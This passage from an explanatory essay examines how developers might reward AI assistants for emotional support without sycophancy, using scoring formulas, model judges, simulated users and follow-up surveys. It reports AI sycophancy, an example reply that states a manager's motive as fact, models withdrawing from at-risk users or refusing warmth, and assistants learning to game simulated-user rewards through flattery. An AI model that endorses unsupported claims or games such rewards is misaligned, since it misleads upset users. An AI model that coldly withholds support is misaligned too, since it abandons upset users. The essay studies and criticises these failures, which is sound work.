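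These questions had correct answers, whereas perhaps only the manager knows why he left out the analyst's name. A reply can also be warm without agreeing, as Chi and colleagues' therapist prompt showed. But a developer who rewards only warmth shouldn't assume that replies will stay accurate.

### Scoring the parts separately

Chi and colleagues recommend treating soothing, reframing and endorsement as separate targets. A simple rule could be:

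score = soothing + reframing − 2 × unwarranted endorsement

A judge would rate each part from 0 to 3. Questions that might bring out another view would count as reframing. Unwarranted endorsement would mean stating a motive, a prediction or a verdict as fact when the user's message doesn't support it. The weights are invented, but unwarranted endorsement counts double so that an assistant can't make up for it with a little extra kindness.

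Here are two replies to the analyst's first message:

- **Agreeing:** "I'm so sorry. You gave that report four months, and he took it because he knew you'd stay quiet. You deserve better than people like him."
- **Open:** "No wonder you're angry, after four months on that report. I can't tell why he did it. Could the directors know from anyone else that you wrote it?"

| | Agreeing | Open |
|---|---|---|
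| Soothing | 3 | 2 |
| Reframing | 0 | 2 |
| Unwarranted endorsement | 3 | 0 |
| Score | 3 + 0 − 6 = −3 | 2 + 2 − 0 = 4 |

If the developer used only the soothing score as the reward, the agreeing reply would score one point higher, which the formula converts to a 73% chance of being preferred. Under the full rule, the open reply scores seven points higher, which gives it a 99.9% chance.

The rule fails badly for the woman whose partner hit her. "I'm so sorry. He was wrong to hit you. Are you safe?" might score 2 for soothing and 0 for reframing. "I'm so sorry. Could he have been under a lot of pressure?" would score 2 for each, so training would favour the dangerous reply. To prevent this, the judge would first have to check whether the message describes clear mistreatment. If it does, the rule should give points for saying plainly that the partner was wrong and none for reframing. Whatever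 the weights, someone still has to decide when agreement is deserved.

Coldness is another risk. A reply that only says "I can't comment on that" would score 0, three points more than the agreeing reply. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) found that a model tended to withdraw from users as they revealed risk factors for suicide over a conversation. The study doesn't show that a penalty caused this, but a penalty on endorsement could make an assistant similarly distant with angry people. *Yes boss the AI that always agrees with you is not helping*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes researchers who penalised a model for agreeing with users who were wrong and ended up with one that disagreed with everything. Requiring a minimum score for soothing would help prevent coldness, and including training examples in which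 the user is right would help prevent needless disagreement.

An assistant rewarded for reframing may do it in every reply. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) warn in *PEER* that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its own attempts, can make emotional support more repetitive. They rewrote some of their training data to reflect different personalities and gave redundant replies less weight. Scoring a whole conversation could also reward one useful reframing without rewarding the fifth. Reframing can annoy people for reasons other than repetition. In *Rewriting the Self* (2026), an AI reframed what people had written about themselves and wrote its versions in the first person. Some people found the results patronising, and one said it felt like the AI was "putting words in my mouth".

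Developers also shouldn't use Chi and colleagues' scoring guide as a reward without changing it, because it describes replies rather than ranking them from bad to good. For example, a reply that accuses the user of expecting people to read their mind can get the highest score for contradicting blame, which counts towards Reframe.

### Who does the scoring

Trained raters should catch more endorsement than ordinary ones, but they are expensive and don't always agree. For OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies in serious mental health conversations. They agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time about whether a reply was desirable. Raters might agree less often on replies to an everyday complaint about a manager, where it is harder to tell sympathy from taking sides.

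Model judges are cheaper, and in Chi and colleagues' study they also came closer to the trained raters' average on endorsement than the ordinary raters, whose kappa was only 0.41. But a model may be a poor judge of its own replies. When GPT-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max both scored replies that GPT-5.3 had written, their agreement was lowest, at 0.36, on whether the therapist replies endorsed the user's interpretation. Those replies may contain the subtlest endorsement, which developers need a judge to catch.

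OpenAI's results also suggest checking model judges against people. Its automated tests rated a new version of GPT-5 as 97% compliant with the company's standards in difficult conversations about emotional reliance on AI, up from 50% for the previous version, implying about 94% fewer undesired replies. Clinicians found 42% fewer, but they compared the new model with GPT-4o and on different conversations, so the figures don't directly contradict each other.

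Using judges from different developers would help, but the judges could still make the same mistakes. People should therefore check some of the replies the judges agree on, as well as those they disagree on.

### Practising on simulated users

Scoring replies one at a time can't show how a long conversation will go. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that in tests by the company Mpathic, leading chatbots mostly avoided dangerous answers about suicide but did worse when a risk was subtle or emerged over a long conversation. Several research groups now train models in whole conversations with simulated users.

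In *RLVER* (2025), another language model plays the user. After each reply, it estimates how the user would feel and updates an emotion score from 0 to 100, which serves as the reward. *MICA* (2026) uses three models, one to play the user, one to track the user's state of mind and one to judge each reply.

A single score at the end of a conversation doesn't show which replies helped. If the simulated analyst finishes calmer after one good question and three bad guesses about her manager, all four replies get the same credit. *EIBench* (2026) addresses this by adding a reward for each turn that makes the simulated user less upset or more willing to engage. Training still rewards the final result too, and the evaluation scores only the final result.

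These methods can reward an assistant for building up to a good result over several messages. But a simulated user's mood during a conversation reflects relief, not recovery. If the simulated analyst cheers up when the assistant calls her manager a thief, the assistant will learn to do that. Rewarding "more willing to engage" is also odd when the user is ruminating, since the best outcome may be that she closes the laptop and goes to sleep. *RLVER* describes its emotion scores as verifiable, but a researcher can verify only how the simulator arrived at a score, not whether a person would feel that way.

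A developer could bring the simulated analyst back on Monday, have her meet the manager, and score how upset she is then. This would at least make recovery the goal. The score would still depend on the developer's assumptions about how people recover, which need testing on real people.

### Asking people the next day

The most direct approach is to ask users later. The assistant could, with the analyst's permission, ask how upset she is about the meeting and ask again the next day. If a user had quarreled with a friend, it could also ask whether the two had talked or made up.

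Such answers would be hard to use for rewarding individual replies. Anger fades anyway, and a night's sleep or a kind word from a colleague could easily matter more than the assistant's reply. Many people wouldn't answer, and those who did might differ from the rest. Feeling calm the next day isn't always the right goal either, since the analyst may need some of her anger to get her name on the report. Rewarding reconciliation would be dangerous if her partner had hit her.

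Delayed answers are more useful for checking other scores. A developer could randomly assign consenting users to an assistant trained on ordinary ratings or one trained on the separate scores, then compare the two groups' distress a day later. To have an 80% chance of detecting a small difference (d = 0.2), the developer would need answers from about 390 people per group, which means enrolling about 590 per group if a third dropped out. That is a small trial for a company with hundreds of millions of users. If the separate scores didn't predict who felt better the next day, the developer would know to change them.

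Asking the question would reduce people's privacy, however, because the company would have to link each person to a conversation they had while upset and keep that link at least until the next day. The question could also start someone ruminating again. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) raises the idea of interviewing people after they have received guidance, because transcripts don't show what they did next. A company could limit the harm by asking only volunteers, asking once, and deleting the conversation after scoring it.

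### What trials have found so far

Anthropic's post also describes a trial of training against one-sided agreement. The company sampled a million conversations with Claude and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automated judge found sycophancy in 9% of these, but in 25% of those about relationships. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations when users pushed back, twice the rate when they didn't. Some users pushed back by giving a lot of one-sided detail, which the analyst could easily do in her second message.

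Anthropic used these patterns to write artificial relationship scenarios. Claude wrote two replies to each, and a second copy of Claude graded how well they followed the company's guidelines. To test the new models, Anthropic had them continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic, presenting the earlier replies as the new models' own. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship conversations, and it also improved on other subjects.

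The new model could change course after a bad start, which is encouraging, but Anthropic changed many other things between the two models and does not say how much the new training contributed. Its sample was of people asking for guidance, not people who only wanted to vent, and Chi and colleagues found more endorsement in replies to venting.

Academic trials have mostly measured the quality of the support. *ESCRAG-R1* (2026) trains a reward model to judge counselling replies from several perspectives and gives the assistant examples of good replies. In *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations* (2026), reinforcement learning taught a model to combine strategies, such as comfort and a suggestion, in one reply more often, but the success rate of its conversations rose only from 32.3% to 34.6%. People who ranked 50 conversations preferred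 models that combined strategies to one that used a single strategy at a time, but they were also expressing preferences and may have overlooked endorsement in the same way.

None of these trials measured whether a real person was less distressed the next day. They show that developers can change how assistants give support, but not that the changes help people recover.

### What the developers' guidelines ask for

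OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI's is the Model Spec. Anthropic's is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which states that it plays a crucial role in training. The table also draws on what the companies have written about these documents.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | Acknowledge feelings without reinforcing ungrounded beliefs | Respond with empathy |
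| Agreement | Avoid sycophancy by default | Speak frankly, and don't give overconfident verdicts after hearing one side |
| Reliance | Support people's relationships with others | Avoid encouraging excessive engagement |

Both companies want a model to be kind without agreeing to everything, which fits the evidence on validation and endorsement. Anthropic's guidance on agreement is closer to the analyst's situation. Its post gives the example of a model telling someone that their partner is "definitely gaslighting" them after hearing only one side, and a model that says "he did it to get promoted" makes the same kind of mistake. OpenAI's guidance on ungrounded beliefs mainly concerns delusions and mania, so its general rule against sycophancy matters more for an ordinary grudge.

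OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that users can override some rules but not others. Truthfulness and objectivity are defaults that a user can change only with an explicit instruction. The analyst could therefore ask ChatGPT to argue her side, but it shouldn't do so just because she is upset. The protection against reliance is stronger. According to an OpenAI employee quoted in *AI craziness mitigation efforts*, the section on respecting real-world ties is at root level, so neither users nor developers can override it. OpenAI also says it doesn't intend to train its models to keep people on the site when that doesn't benefit them.

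OpenAI's sample replies show how hard this is to put into practice. When a user says they prefer talking to AI, one reply encourages them to connect with other people but ends by asking what makes conversations with the AI feel easier or better. That question invites the user to stay and talk about the AI. Asking who they had enjoyed talking to lately would have followed the guideline better.

Written rules also don't guarantee behaviour. The Model Spec already prohibited sycophancy when OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, as *SpecEval* (2025) points out. OpenAI has since reported that compliance with the whole document rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, but an overall figure can't show how often a model endorses a guess about someone's manager. A developer could measure this by testing each new model on one-sided complaints, including some in which the other person was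 plainly in the wrong. It would need to publish both how often the model agreed with a guess and how often it failed to agree with someone who was right.
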